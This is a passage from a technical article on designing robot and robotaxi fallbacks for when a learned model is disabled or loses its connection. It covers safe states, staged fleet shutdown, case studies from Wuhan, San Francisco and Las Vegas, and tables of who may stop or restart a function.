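| Set the box on a shelf | A view of free space | Only if another program can find free space |
| Drive to a refuge | A laser scanner, a stored map and a free place | Yes, if the robot can check on arrival that the place is free |
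| Programmed picking | The position of each item | Only for items in known positions |
| Remote human control | A network and camera images | No |
| Help from a person at the robot | Local controls and a trained person | Yes, though it may take time |

The requirement for separate sensing is the easiest to overlook, because a camera keeps working after the model is switched off. If only the picking model can detect from the images whether the gripper holds a box, then without it the safety controller gets the same readings from a full gripper and an empty one. The controller must either open the gripper and sometimes drop a box, or keep the gripper closed even when it is empty.

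Wan and colleagues prove that when two situations produce identical sensor readings but require different safe decisions, a rule that permits the dangerous action at most 1% of the time can permit the useful one at most 1% of the time. Better software cannot overcome this limit, but a cheap contact switch in the gripper can do so by distinguishing the two situations.

Two controllers can also fail together if they share a computer, as the Shanghai team warned. Nesti and colleagues reduce this risk by using a hypervisor, a small supervising program, to divide a single chip into two isolated domains. One runs the neural network under an ordinary operating system, and the other handles sensing, motor commands, monitoring and the safe controller. If the ordinary operating system crashes, the second domain should keep running. Both domains still stop if the chip loses power, so the brakes must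 engage without a signal from the chip.

In that design, where the sensors connect is as important as the isolation. The safety domain reads the sensors itself, so it doesn't depend on the other domain for measurements. In many robots, though, camera images go straight to the computer that runs the model. If that computer freezes, the fallback has to work without camera images.

### A four-step ladder with the model off

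Designers often arrange fallbacks in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a learned policy and other programs propose several actions, a learned predictor ranks them, and a safety check with fixed rules rejects the unsafe ones. If the check rejects them all, the robot stops, recovers by reversing its latest motion, replans with more proposals, or asks a person to take control.

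In their definition, the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds. But they also say that a safe stop, the first step, is always available, so under a literal reading the robot would never try the others. The sequence makes more sense if the robot always stops first and then uses the other steps to get moving again.

The stop works with every learned model off. The system permits an action only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards, which is the Simplex rule in another form. The check contains no learned parameters, so retraining the models does not change it. But it relies on a correct description of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues note that this description can be wrong when a load lengthens the stopping distance, the depth sensor misses a transparent obstacle, or a person steps into the path after the check.

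With the model off, recovery works only in part. The robot can still replay its recent motion backwards, which is a good way to take an arm out of a shelf. But recovery is meant to end at the last state in which a proposed action passed the check, and that state may no longer be a useful place to stop. The robot then needs a different stopping point, such as a posture from which a programmed motion can fold the arm. It must also check that the path back is clear, because a box may have fallen into it, and it should not reverse the gripper's actions blindly.

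Replanning loses most of its value when the learned policy is switched off. Zhong and colleagues draw proposals from the policy, an optimiser that starts from the policy's suggestion, and a library of skills such as grasping and retreating. The optimiser then needs another starting point, and the library can help only if its skills don't depend on the same model. The robot might still find a way to retreat, but it probably won't be able to pick the bag.

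Repeated attempts can also weaken a safety check. Suppose a check wrongly passes each unsafe proposal with a 5% chance. As Wan and colleagues show, if the errors are independent and the robot tries ten unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The check in the four-step system follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same answer for the same proposal and map. But if the map omits a glass panel, the check can approve a path through the panel, and a larger and more varied set of proposals is more likely to include such a path. A robot with its model off should therefore make few attempts and then stay still.

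With the model switched off, the robot can still ask a person for help, but it needs a network connection. The person also needs images that don't pass through any step the disabled model performs.

Zhong and colleagues tested the complete system in 600 simulated attempts. It used the fallback in 8% of them, and its recovery rate was 70%. The learned policy was running throughout, so these figures don't show how well the ladder works after someone has switched the policy off.

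### Lost power and lost connections

Under point 1.2.6 of Annex III to the European Union's machinery Regulation, the loss, return or fluctuation of the power supply or communication network must not lead to a hazardous situation. The Annex then lists points that need particular attention, most of which apply directly to a picking robot.

Moving parts and held items must not fall or fly off. A gripper that closes by spring and opens by motor keeps hold of a box when the battery cuts out. A vacuum gripper lets go unless a valve traps the vacuum, and even then leakage limits how long it can hold.

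The machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way if the change could be dangerous. Suppose the fleet server has lowered the speed limit in one aisle to 0.5 m/s because people are working there. A robot that loses its connection in that aisle must keep the lower limit. If it went back to a default of 1.5 m/s, its stopping distance would grow from 0.3 m to 1.6 m, and the server could no longer correct the limit.

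The return of the network needs as much care as its loss, because the machine must not start unexpectedly. When the connection returns, the robot should not resume its old task, just as it should not after a version change, because a technician may have reached into the gripper while the robot was offline.

The loss must not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A robot that has begun to brake must finish braking without further messages. It is less clear whether a command counts as "given" if the server sent it but the robot never received it. The Regulation has a stricter rule for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. The same method would suit robots that depend on a fleet server, because they would stop without a command when the signals stopped arriving.

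Protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop. An on-board laser scanner easily meets this requirement during a network failure. But a robot that relies on a ceiling camera to warn it of people round a corner has to stop when the failure cuts off the warnings.

Point 1.2.6 concerns only danger, so a robot that stops safely complies even if it picks nothing all day. It doesn't clearly cover a model that someone switches off while the power and network are working normally. The broader point 1.2.1 still applies, because it requires control systems that prevent hazardous situations.

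### Robots that depend on a cloud model

A robot that runs much of its model in the cloud, like the one in *Gemini Robotics*, may not immediately detect that it has lost its policy. Cloud models often send a short series of motions, which the robot can keep executing after the connection fails. If a series lasts one second and the arm moves at 0.8 m/s, the gripper can travel 80 cm without a new command. Each series therefore needs an expiry time. A limit of 0.3 seconds would cut the distance to 24 cm, plus the stopping distance.

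The robot should time the model's replies instead of only checking the connection. If the supplier's server freezes, the connection may still look normal while no new motions arrive.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often a remote model misses its deadline under good conditions. They ran their learned predictor on a server that the robot's computer reached over a fast local network. The median decision took 165 milliseconds, and 0.4% of decisions exceeded the limit of 300 milliseconds and triggered the on-board fallback. For a robot that makes one decision after another, that is about one fallback every 41 seconds. They also report that the slowest 1% of decisions took at least 310 milliseconds, so the real share over the limit may be at least 1%.

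In a fleet of 40 such robots, somewhere a robot would go into fallback about once a second. If every missed reply caused a full shutdown, the warehouse would come to a standstill, so the response should grow with the length of the gap. For example:

- after 0.3 seconds, discard old motions and begin to slow down
- after 2 seconds, hold position
- after 30 seconds, put the load in the tray and fold the arm
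- after 5 minutes, cut motor power and request a technician

In the system that Zhong and colleagues tested, a lost connection removes only the predictor. The policy and the safety check run on the robot, so it can keep working. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 55% of attempts without the predictor and 62% with it, and collided in 4% and 3% respectively. This loss is mild, but a robot whose policy runs in the cloud has no comparable fallback when the connection drops.

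The robot's supplier could add a smaller learned model that runs on board. This model passes the independence test for a network failure because it needs no connection. It may not pass if the operator has withdrawn the large model for tearing bags, because a small model trained on the same data, or trained to copy the large one, may tear them too.

The robot's response therefore has to depend on why it lost the model. It may use the small model when the connection fails, but not after a deactivation unless someone has approved the small model separately. A robot that was offline when the operator deactivated picking would keep picking with the small model, because it never received the order. The fleet server can limit this error by giving each robot a permission to pick that expires after ten minutes, and renewing it until picking is deactivated. A robot that loses its connection can then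 pick with the small model for at most ten minutes.

### The example robot, state by state

The table below applies when the operator disables the picking model or the robot loses its connection. An emergency stop overrides all of it.

| What the robot is doing | At once | Next | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Blocks arm motion | Accepts driving jobs if it is still connected | Parked with its arm folded |
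| Driving | Continues if only picking is off; brakes if it has lost its connection or its navigation | Moves to the side of the aisle if conventional navigation works and the rules for the site allow it | Stationary with its brakes on |
| Reaching into a shelf | Stops the arm with the motors on and keeps the wheels still | Retraces its recent path slowly and stops at any unexpected contact | Arm folded, arm motors off |
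| Holding a box | Stops and keeps the gripper closed | Lowers the box into its tray with a pre-taught motion | Box in the tray, arm folded, arm motors off |

A moving robot brakes when it loses its connection to the server, even though its scanner and map still work. It could often continue safely, but it would have no traffic control, and another robot may have the right of way at the next crossing. In a warehouse with few robots and wide aisles, the designer could reasonably let it continue to the last point the server had cleared it to reach.

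If the arm cannot leave the shelf, perhaps because a bag has caught on the gripper, the robot should stay where it is with the gripper closed and call for a person. If the tray is full, the robot lowers the box as far as it can and holds it there. Both positions are safe for a while, but they depend on motor power or working brakes, so someone has to reach the robot before the battery runs out. All of these fallbacks also assume the robot stays upright when it stops, which is true of a wheeled base but may not be true of a legged robot.

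## When stopping is itself dangerous

A stopped robot is safe only if it stays where it stops, holds nothing dangerous, supports nobody, stands where nothing will hit it, and is one of only a few robots stopping at the same time. Warehouse robots usually meet these conditions, and people often generalise from them to assume that any stopped robot is safe. A wheeled robot that halts in a closed aisle with its arm folded, for example, is almost harmless. Humanoids, care robots and driverless cars often don't meet the conditions, and a single command that switches off a whole fleet can stop every robot in it at once.

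### Robots that fall when the power goes

A robot that balances on two legs constantly corrects small tilts, and without power the corrections end. As a rough model, treat a humanoid 1.7 m tall as a rigid rod that pivots at its feet. For height *L*, gravity *g* and a small initial lean *θ*₀, the lean after *t* seconds is about

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*kt*), where *k* = √(3*g*/2*L*) ≈ 2.9 per second.

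If a humanoid about 1.7 m tall loses power and topples like a rigid rod pivoting at its feet, a lean of 2° grows to 30° in about 1.2 seconds. Its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), or roughly 7 m/s, where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the robot's height. A real humanoid would fall differently because its knees would fold, but anyone standing within a body length of it would still have little more than a second to move.

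A category 0 stop, which cuts motor power at once, is therefore a poor default for such a robot. The robot should crouch or sit before losing power, so even its emergency stop depends on its motors, joint sensors and balance controller working for another second or two.

This is awkward if the AI function someone wants to switch off is walking itself. The designer can let the learned policy complete the crouch, but that means relying on a policy that someone has just decided not to trust. A conventional crouching controller avoids this, but it can take over only from postures close to balance. A robot on one foot in mid-stride may be outside that range, so the controller may have to wait a fraction of a second for the other foot to land.

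Existing safety standards do not cover this hazard well. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and that the main standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the responsible committee had begun its consultation. Its requirements may change because it must still pass a wider vote before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

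The draft covers self-balancing industrial robots, which "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but the draft covers them only in places where the public has restricted access or none. A separate second part will deal with fitting them into a particular workplace. The draft also excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid.

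### A hot pan and a half-lifted patient

Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a pan with a litre of oil at 180 °C over a lit gas burner when someone deactivates its cooking policy. If the arm freezes, the burner keeps heating the oil. The oil needs about 1.8 kJ to warm by one degree, so if it receives 1 kW, its temperature rises by about 0.56 °C per second. Ignoring heat losses, it reaches 360 °C, roughly where cooking oil can ignite by itself, after about five and a half minutes.

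Holding still is therefore safe for only the first minute or two. A pre-taught motion could move the pan to a cold surface, but it would have to be slow to avoid spilling the oil. The best remedy is probably a valve outside the robot that shuts off the gas whenever the cooking function stops, even if the arm has jammed.

Suppose a care robot has lifted a patient out of bed and is turning towards a wheelchair. Locking its brakes would leave the patient hanging in the air, perhaps frightened or in pain, and relaxing its joints would drop them. The robot can make the patient safe only by moving them to the chair or back to the bed.

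A remote command to deactivate this robot should therefore prevent new lifts and let a simple, verified controller finish lowering the patient. If the lowering mechanism has failed, a carer needs a hand-operated release that lowers the patient slowly without power. The emergency stop should still halt the robot at once, because the person who presses it can see the patient and may be stopping an arm that is crushing someone.

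If a robot that supports a walking patient brakes hard, the patient's body keeps moving forward. The robot should slow down gradually, then stay rigid until the patient has sat down or taken hold of something else.

### What happened in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across the city of Wuhan. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reports the police's first account that calls began at around 8:57 p.m., all passengers got out safely, and nobody was injured. The police also said that a preliminary investigation suggested a system failure. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer gives a figure of at least 100 cars.

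The Next Web (2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang reports that one passenger's usual 20-minute trip took almost two hours. The passenger's car had stopped on an elevated road, and although he could open the doors, he stayed inside because of the traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

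The passenger also said that his car pulled off the main carriageway once the in-car SOS system responded. If he is right, at least one car had stopped in a live lane even though it could still drive.

Nobody has publicly established the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. An automated message in the passenger's car also mentioned a "network issue". By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was stating as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost their cloud connection and that this had triggered a stop designed to minimise risk.

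Other reports give a different explanation. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường, Trung Quốc dừng cấp phép*, a Vietnamese report that puts the number of cars at about 200, cites an unnamed source who said Baidu engineers had ordered them to stop in order to collect data. Zougla's *Πάγωσαν" 200 αυτοκινούμενα ταξί στη μέση του δρόμου*, a Greek report, adds that the data concerned a technical problem. Both reports are second-hand, and Baidu has not confirmed the claim. The two explanations could both be true if the engineers wanted to examine a communication fault.

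Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. In August, Baidu (2026) told investors that it had carried out a "systematic review" of its driving systems and operations, but gave no cause for the stoppage. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that the company had still not disclosed the cause, although passengers in some outer districts could order cars again. On 27 November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) described only an abnormal stoppage, and said that Baidu was running road tests in one district before resuming commercial service in batches. China had meanwhile suspended new permits for driverless cars, but the freeze had ended by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

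The two explanations point to different design faults. If a lost connection stopped the cars, their local fallback should have taken them to the roadside. If engineers ordered the stop, the command should have taken account of where each car was. Either way, one event stopped about a hundred cars at once, a risk that failure rates for single cars do not reveal. Suppose each of 1,000 cars independently breaks down in traffic once every 100 days and blocks the road for ten minutes. On average, 0.07 cars are blocking a road at any moment, whereas a shared fault can raise that number to 100 within a minute.

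Stopped robots can cause collisions indoors too. If a warehouse robot stops 4 m beyond a blind corner, a forklift comes round at 3 m/s and its driver takes one second to react, the forklift travels 3 m before it starts braking. Braking at 1.5 m/s², it needs another 3 m to stop but has only 1 m left, so it hits the robot at about 2.4 m/s.

### The queue for remote help in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its cars responded. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

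A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. If *λ* requests arrive each hour and the staff can answer *μ*, the queue after *t* hours is (*λ* − *μ*)*t*, and a new request waits (*λ* − *μ*)*t*/*μ* hours. Take 20 people who need one minute per request, which gives them a capacity of 1,200 an hour. On a normal day they receive 600 requests an hour and are idle half the time. If a power cut triples that to 1,800, a car that sends a request one hour later waits 30 minutes. Even if demand then drops straight back to normal, clearing the queue takes another hour. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo does not give its own.)

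Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that wireless communication might have failed, that the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff recommended, or that the company might have been poor at sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's explanation fits the last of these best, though a shortage of staff alone could also have caused the backlog. Waymo does not mention the mobile networks, which the outage also disrupted, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

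Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste time, because a car at the back of a jam cannot move, even with permission, until the car in front does. The staff need to see the whole jam so they can free the blocking cars first.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves, but by then others were already moving the cars. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars and quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department. She told a hearing in March that public safety officers were having to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance".

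Smith wants SAE J3016, the industry's standard for levels of driving automation, to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not. The same test is useful for robots. If a robot in its safe state needs a person to rescue it within minutes, the operator has to count that person as part of the safety system.

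### A Zoox car at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas (location from The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*). The smoke hid a fire scene that no cones marked off. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed. Afterward, the firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes.

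Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events, but it still recalled the software on all 105 vehicles. In the meantime, it strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. The recall concerns the failure to detect smoke, which is why the car was there. But stopping did not solve the problem, since a stationary car can also obstruct hoses and fire engines. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US road-safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

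Remote guidance worked here because only one car needed it and the connection held. Neither condition was assured during the San Francisco power cut.

### Choosing the safe state by situation

Designers can decide in advance which safe state suits each situation, and what equipment must still work for the robot to reach it.

| Situation when the model goes off | Result of a plain stop | Better safe state | What must still work |
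|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a closed aisle | Usually harmless | The same | Brakes |
| Humanoid taking a step | It falls if power goes off | Seated or crouching, then power off | Motors, joint sensors, balance controller |
| Arm holding oil over a flame | The oil overheats | Gas off, pan on a cold surface | Gas valve, pre-taught motion |
| Robot lifting a patient | The patient hangs in the air | Patient on the bed or chair | Verified lowering controller or manual release |
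| Robot just past a blind corner | A forklift may hit it | Stopped where drivers can see it | Scanner, stored map, drive motors |
| Car in a live lane | Other cars may hit it | Parked at the roadside | On-board driving that needs no network |
| Car at a fire scene | It obstructs the crews | Outside the scene | A clear way out and a driver, local or remote |

The robot needs a way to tell these situations apart with the model off. A map can mark blind corners and fire exits, and a contact switch can show that a sling is carrying weight. Smoke is much harder to recognise with simple sensors.

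It also helps to choose the safe state before entering a risky place. Many drivers do this at a junction by waiting until there is room on the far side. A warehouse robot could likewise enter a crossing only if its conventional controller could drive it out again without the model or the server. The robot would wait a little more often but be much less likely to get stuck in a crossing.

### Enough remote help for simultaneous failures

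If each of a warehouse's 40 robots needs five minutes of help from a remote assistant once in an eight-hour shift, the calls add up to 200 minutes, less than half of one person's shift, so an operator that plans for the average would employ one assistant. If all 40 robots stop together and must be clear of the aisles within 20 minutes, the operator needs 10 assistants (40 × 5 / 20).

Few operators would keep ten people on standby to free stopped robots. They could train packing staff to move robots by hand, or reduce the number of robots that need a person. If 34 of the 40 robots can park safely by themselves, two assistants can free the other six in 15 minutes. They should free robots that block an exit or another robot before those that are only standing idle.

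The operator should also look for requests that many robots would send at once because of a shared event. Cars occasionally send a request about a dark traffic light, but a citywide power outage produces thousands of these requests. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross intersections more decisively. A warehouse could similarly apply one person's answer, such as "aisle 6 is closed", to every robot that has the same question.

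### Switching off a fleet in stages

A deactivation command combines two instructions that are better given separately. The instruction to take no new picks can go to all 40 robots at once because it does not stop anything abruptly. The instruction to leave the aisles and park should go out in groups.

Suppose the operator sends eight robots every two minutes. The last group receives the order after eight minutes, and the average delay is four minutes, or 160 robot-minutes for the fleet. If the robots kept picking once a minute and version 15 spoiled one extra item in a hundred, the delay would damage one or two more items. The extra damage should be lower because new picks are already forbidden. The delay would be acceptable if the only harm were torn bags, but if the arms were swinging at people, the operator should stop all the robots immediately and accept blocked aisles.

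The fleet server cannot stagger the robots' stops once the network has failed, so the robots have to do it themselves. The expiring permissions described earlier limit how long a disconnected robot may keep working, but if the server renews all 40 ten-minute permissions at the same moment, they will also expire together. If it renews each one every five minutes, but at different times, the robots will have between five and ten minutes left when the connection drops. They will then stop over a period of five minutes, about one every 7.5 seconds. This suits functions that are safe to continue offline for up to ten minutes. A robot that needs the server to avoid other traffic still has to brake when the connection drops.

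### The case for a plain stop

Engineers have good reasons to distrust elaborate fallbacks. A fallback runs rarely, often when sensors or software have already failed, and a robot that moves in that condition can hurt someone it would not have hurt by staying still. The robot must also identify its situation correctly. If a care robot wrongly registers its sling as empty, it may fold its arms with a patient in them. Waymo added its confirmation checks as a precaution, but they caused delays during the power cut.

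The choice between a plain stop and a more elaborate fallback can be close, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose a plain stop causes harm once in 1,000 uses, and the fallback prevents 90% of those cases but malfunctions once in 500 uses. If a quarter of the malfunctions cause harm, the fallback is safer, with 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 harmful events per 1,000 uses, but if half do, the total rises to 1.1 and the plain stop is safer. To show with 95% confidence that the malfunction rate is no higher than one in 500, engineers would need about 1,500 consecutive trials without a malfunction, and a similar number for each situation with its own fallback.

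This argument is strong for a wheeled robot in a closed aisle, where a plain stop does little harm and a more complicated response would gain little. It is much weaker for a humanoid near people or a car on a ring road, where a plain stop is known to be seriously dangerous. Designers of those machines cannot avoid the extra complexity, but they can move much of it out of the software. A gas valve, a manual release on a patient lift and a rule that keeps people out of a humanoid's falling distance all work without the robot having to assess its situation.

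## Who may stop a function and who may restart it

A person or a program has to order a robot into its safe state. In the warehouse, that could be a packer standing beside an arm, a model supplier in another country or a monitoring program. SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, describes a common industrial rule under which employees may stop unsafe work, but a designated person restarts it. The same rule suits robots because a wrong restart can do more harm than a needless stop.

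### Why stopping should be easy and restarting hard

Suppose a stop costs *C* whether or not the robot has a fault, and carrying on with a real fault costs *H*. If the probability of a fault is *p*, carrying on costs *pH* on average. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

If an hour's pause in picking on all 40 robots costs 500 euros and an injury costs 100,000, the threshold for pausing is 0.5%. A supervisor who sees a 1% chance that the arms are dangerous should therefore pause them, even though 99 in 100 such pauses will be needless. A hundred pauses cost 50,000 euros and prevent one injury costing 100,000.

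The same 0.5% applies to a restart. A person needs only a small suspicion to stop the arms, and one odd movement can supply it, but whoever restarts them must be at least 99.5% sure that the fault has gone or never existed. Nobody can be that sure from looking at a motionless arm, so that person needs logs, test results and usually an explanation of the cause.

Letting more people stop the robots also makes it more likely that someone will catch a dangerous fault, but letting more people restart them on their own makes a mistaken restart more likely. If each person near the robots has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous fault, five people who may each stop the robots have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of catching it. If five people may each restart the robots, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that they are safe, the chance that at least one of them restarts a dangerous robot is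 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Requiring two people to agree to a restart reduces that chance to 0.05², or 0.25%.

These figures assume independent judgements, which is optimistic. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites the bystander effect as a reason workers who notice something unsafe may not speak up. If each of the five relies on the others to act, and each one's chance of acting falls to 10%, the group catches only 41% of faults. An operator should therefore let everyone stop the robots and also assign at least one person on each shift to watch them.

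Boston Dynamics offers a similar arrangement on Spot, its four-legged robot. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop for which the customer registers one or more controlling devices or programs, called endpoints. The motors can have power only while every endpoint keeps checking in and none is requesting a stop. Any endpoint can cut the power at once or make the robot sit down first. Withdrawing a stop request allows the motors to start, but someone must still switch them on. Since version 3.3 of the software, customers can also run the robot without this service.

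### When the stop itself can hurt someone

If an abrupt stop causes harm that costs *D* on average, the threshold rises to (*C* + *D*)/*H*. The table uses the same 500 and 100,000 euros, with invented values for *D*.

| Situation | *D* in euros | Stop abruptly if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a closed aisle | 0 | 0.5% |
| Wheeled robot just past a blind corner | 2,000 | 2.5% |
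| Care robot with a patient half lifted | 20,000 | 20.5% |
| Humanoid in mid-step beside a person | 120,000 | No probability is high enough |

The carer should not wait until a fault is 20% likely, because the robot can stop more gently by lowering the patient and then refusing new lifts. *D* is then close to zero, and the threshold falls back to about 0.5%. Many people can safely be allowed to order this gentler stop. Only someone who can see the robot and whatever it is holding, or the robot's own safety controller, should trigger an immediate stop.

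A stop also becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. At 500 euros an hour, keeping the picking function off for ten 16-hour days costs 80,000 euros. An operator that weighs this against the 100,000 euros for an injury might justify restarting the function despite a probable fault. It should look for a restriction or a rollback on the first day, before the losses build up.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

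Waymo runs its own cars, so it can decide alone whether to stop or restart a function. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that might drive through freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee imposed restrictions, and its Safety Board decided on the recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
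| From 20 April | The committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until Waymo has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving until Waymo has found and addressed the causes |
| 1 June | The Safety Board asks for more information |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
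| 16 June | Waymo begins to install the corrected software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | Every vehicle capable of driverless operation has the correction |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides begin to return, starting in Phoenix |

The committee restricted the cars within a day of the May incidents, before it knew their causes. The Safety Board took another 20 days to decide on a recall, but that delay did little harm because the restriction already covered the dangerous driving. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the cars kept working on surface streets, so the restriction removed only part of the service.

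Waymo had to put operational measures in place, including better awareness of freeway closures, before ending the April restriction, whereas ending the May restriction required it to find and address the root causes. The May condition is better because knowing about planned closures does not correct software that enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard. NHTSA's report doesn't give the April restriction's end date or the cities it covered, so the seven Bay Area incidents do not prove that Waymo lifted it too soon.

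Freeway driving resumed 37 days after the May restriction and four days before the last vehicle had the correction. That sequence is safe if only corrected cars returned, which the filing doesn't specify. Passengers waited longer, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported the public return to Phoenix freeways at the end of July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow. The filing names the bodies that restricted driving and ordered the recall, but not the person or committee that approved the return. A robot operator's own records should also name who approved a return.

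### An authority table for the warehouse

Anyone next to one of the 40 robots may press its emergency stop. The operator and its suppliers could agree on the following table for everything else. A remote pause lets the robot put down its load and reach a safe state before it stops.

| | Pause | Restrict | Roll back | Deactivate | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person beside the robot | Yes, that robot | Asks the supervisor | No | Asks the supervisor | No |
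| Shift supervisor | Yes, any or all robots | Yes, to settings tested in advance | Asks the safety lead | Yes | Only after a pause with a known, harmless cause |
| Operator's safety lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; after deactivation, only with the responsible supplier's agreement |
| Remote operations staff | Yes | Yes, to settings tested in advance | Only on the safety lead's order | Asks the safety lead | No |
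| Manufacturer | Asks the site | Yes, with notice | Advises and supplies its software | Only for danger to people | Confirms that its parts are sound |
| Model supplier | Halts installation; asks the site to pause | Advises | Advises and supplies the version | Only for danger to people or under a legal order | Confirms that the model is fit to run |
| Automatic monitor | Yes | Yes, to preset limits | Only during a new version's trial | No; its pause stays until a person decides | Only after a brief, harmless interruption |

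The safety lead decides on rollbacks because a rollback stops the robots and then restarts them on an earlier version of the software, which may have an old security hole or no longer suit the shelves. The monitor may roll back during a trial because the site has barely changed and the supplier has prepared for that step. Even then, the restored version must pass its checks before the arms move.

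A supervisor who deactivates picking as a precaution cannot turn it back on, which may annoy her if she finds an innocent explanation ten minutes later. She should normally pause it first.

#### Deputies and time limits

Restarting the function needs more deputies than stopping it, because many people can already stop it. The warehouse works 16 hours a day, 112 hours a week, so at least three people on 40-hour weeks must be able to act as safety lead, and a fourth is sensible to cover holidays and illness. The supervisor on duty should not be one of them, since she would be approving restarts while trying to meet her own shift's targets. If nobody with authority to restart is available, the picking function stays off and people pick by hand.

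Time limits prevent a temporary decision from becoming permanent without anyone's attention:

- A pause lasts up to one hour. By then the supervisor must have restarted picking, if the table allows it, or deactivated it.
- The safety lead reviews any restriction from outside the site within 24 hours. It stays in force until she does.
- An approval to restart lapses after one shift, because the robots or the building may have changed.

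A robot should not restart just because a deadline has passed. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example policy for Spot that follows this principle. If check-ins stop, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, begins an automatic return after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60.

#### Records

Each stop needs a record that the next shift can understand. An invented one might look like this:

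```
paused:             6 October, 09:12, picking, all 40 robots
by:                 shift supervisor
reason:             arm on robot 17 swung past its tray twice
version:            picking-15
evidence saved:     images and joint data, 08:40 to 09:12
deactivated:        6 October, 10:05, by deputy safety lead
cause:              loose wrist camera on robot 17
restart condition:  all cameras checked; 3,000 supervised picks
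                    on robots 1 to 6 without a swing
objections:         none
approved:           safety lead and manufacturer
restarted:          8 October, 07:30, six robots first
```

The record includes the cause because even 3,000 clean picks are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, they do not rule out a swing in about one pick in 1,000. The whole fleet makes 2,400 picks an hour, so that would mean more than two swings an hour. Finding that one camera was loose and the other 39 were tight is much stronger evidence than another day of test picks would be.

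SHRM advises managers to review every stop-work report promptly and to tell the workforce about the incident, the correction and the lessons. Sharing this information also shows staff that someone reads the reports.

#### Disagreements

While people disagree about a restart, the function should stay off or restricted. If the model supplier considers version 15 fit but the safety lead doesn't, she can keep it off. It also stays off if she is satisfied but the supplier warns of a danger. If a robot is holding a patient, however, staying still may be more dangerous, so the person who can see the robot should decide.

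A packer may still think a robot is unsafe after the safety lead has cleared it. SHRM reports advice to give such a person another job, with absolutely no retribution. The objection should also be recorded, because the packer may be right.

A veto can be misused or last too long, so anyone from the firms who objects should explain within a day what evidence would settle the matter. If the dispute continues, the site director can decide after hearing from an engineer outside the production team. The director should not be able to overrule a manufacturer's written warning of danger to people.

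### What the machinery Regulation requires

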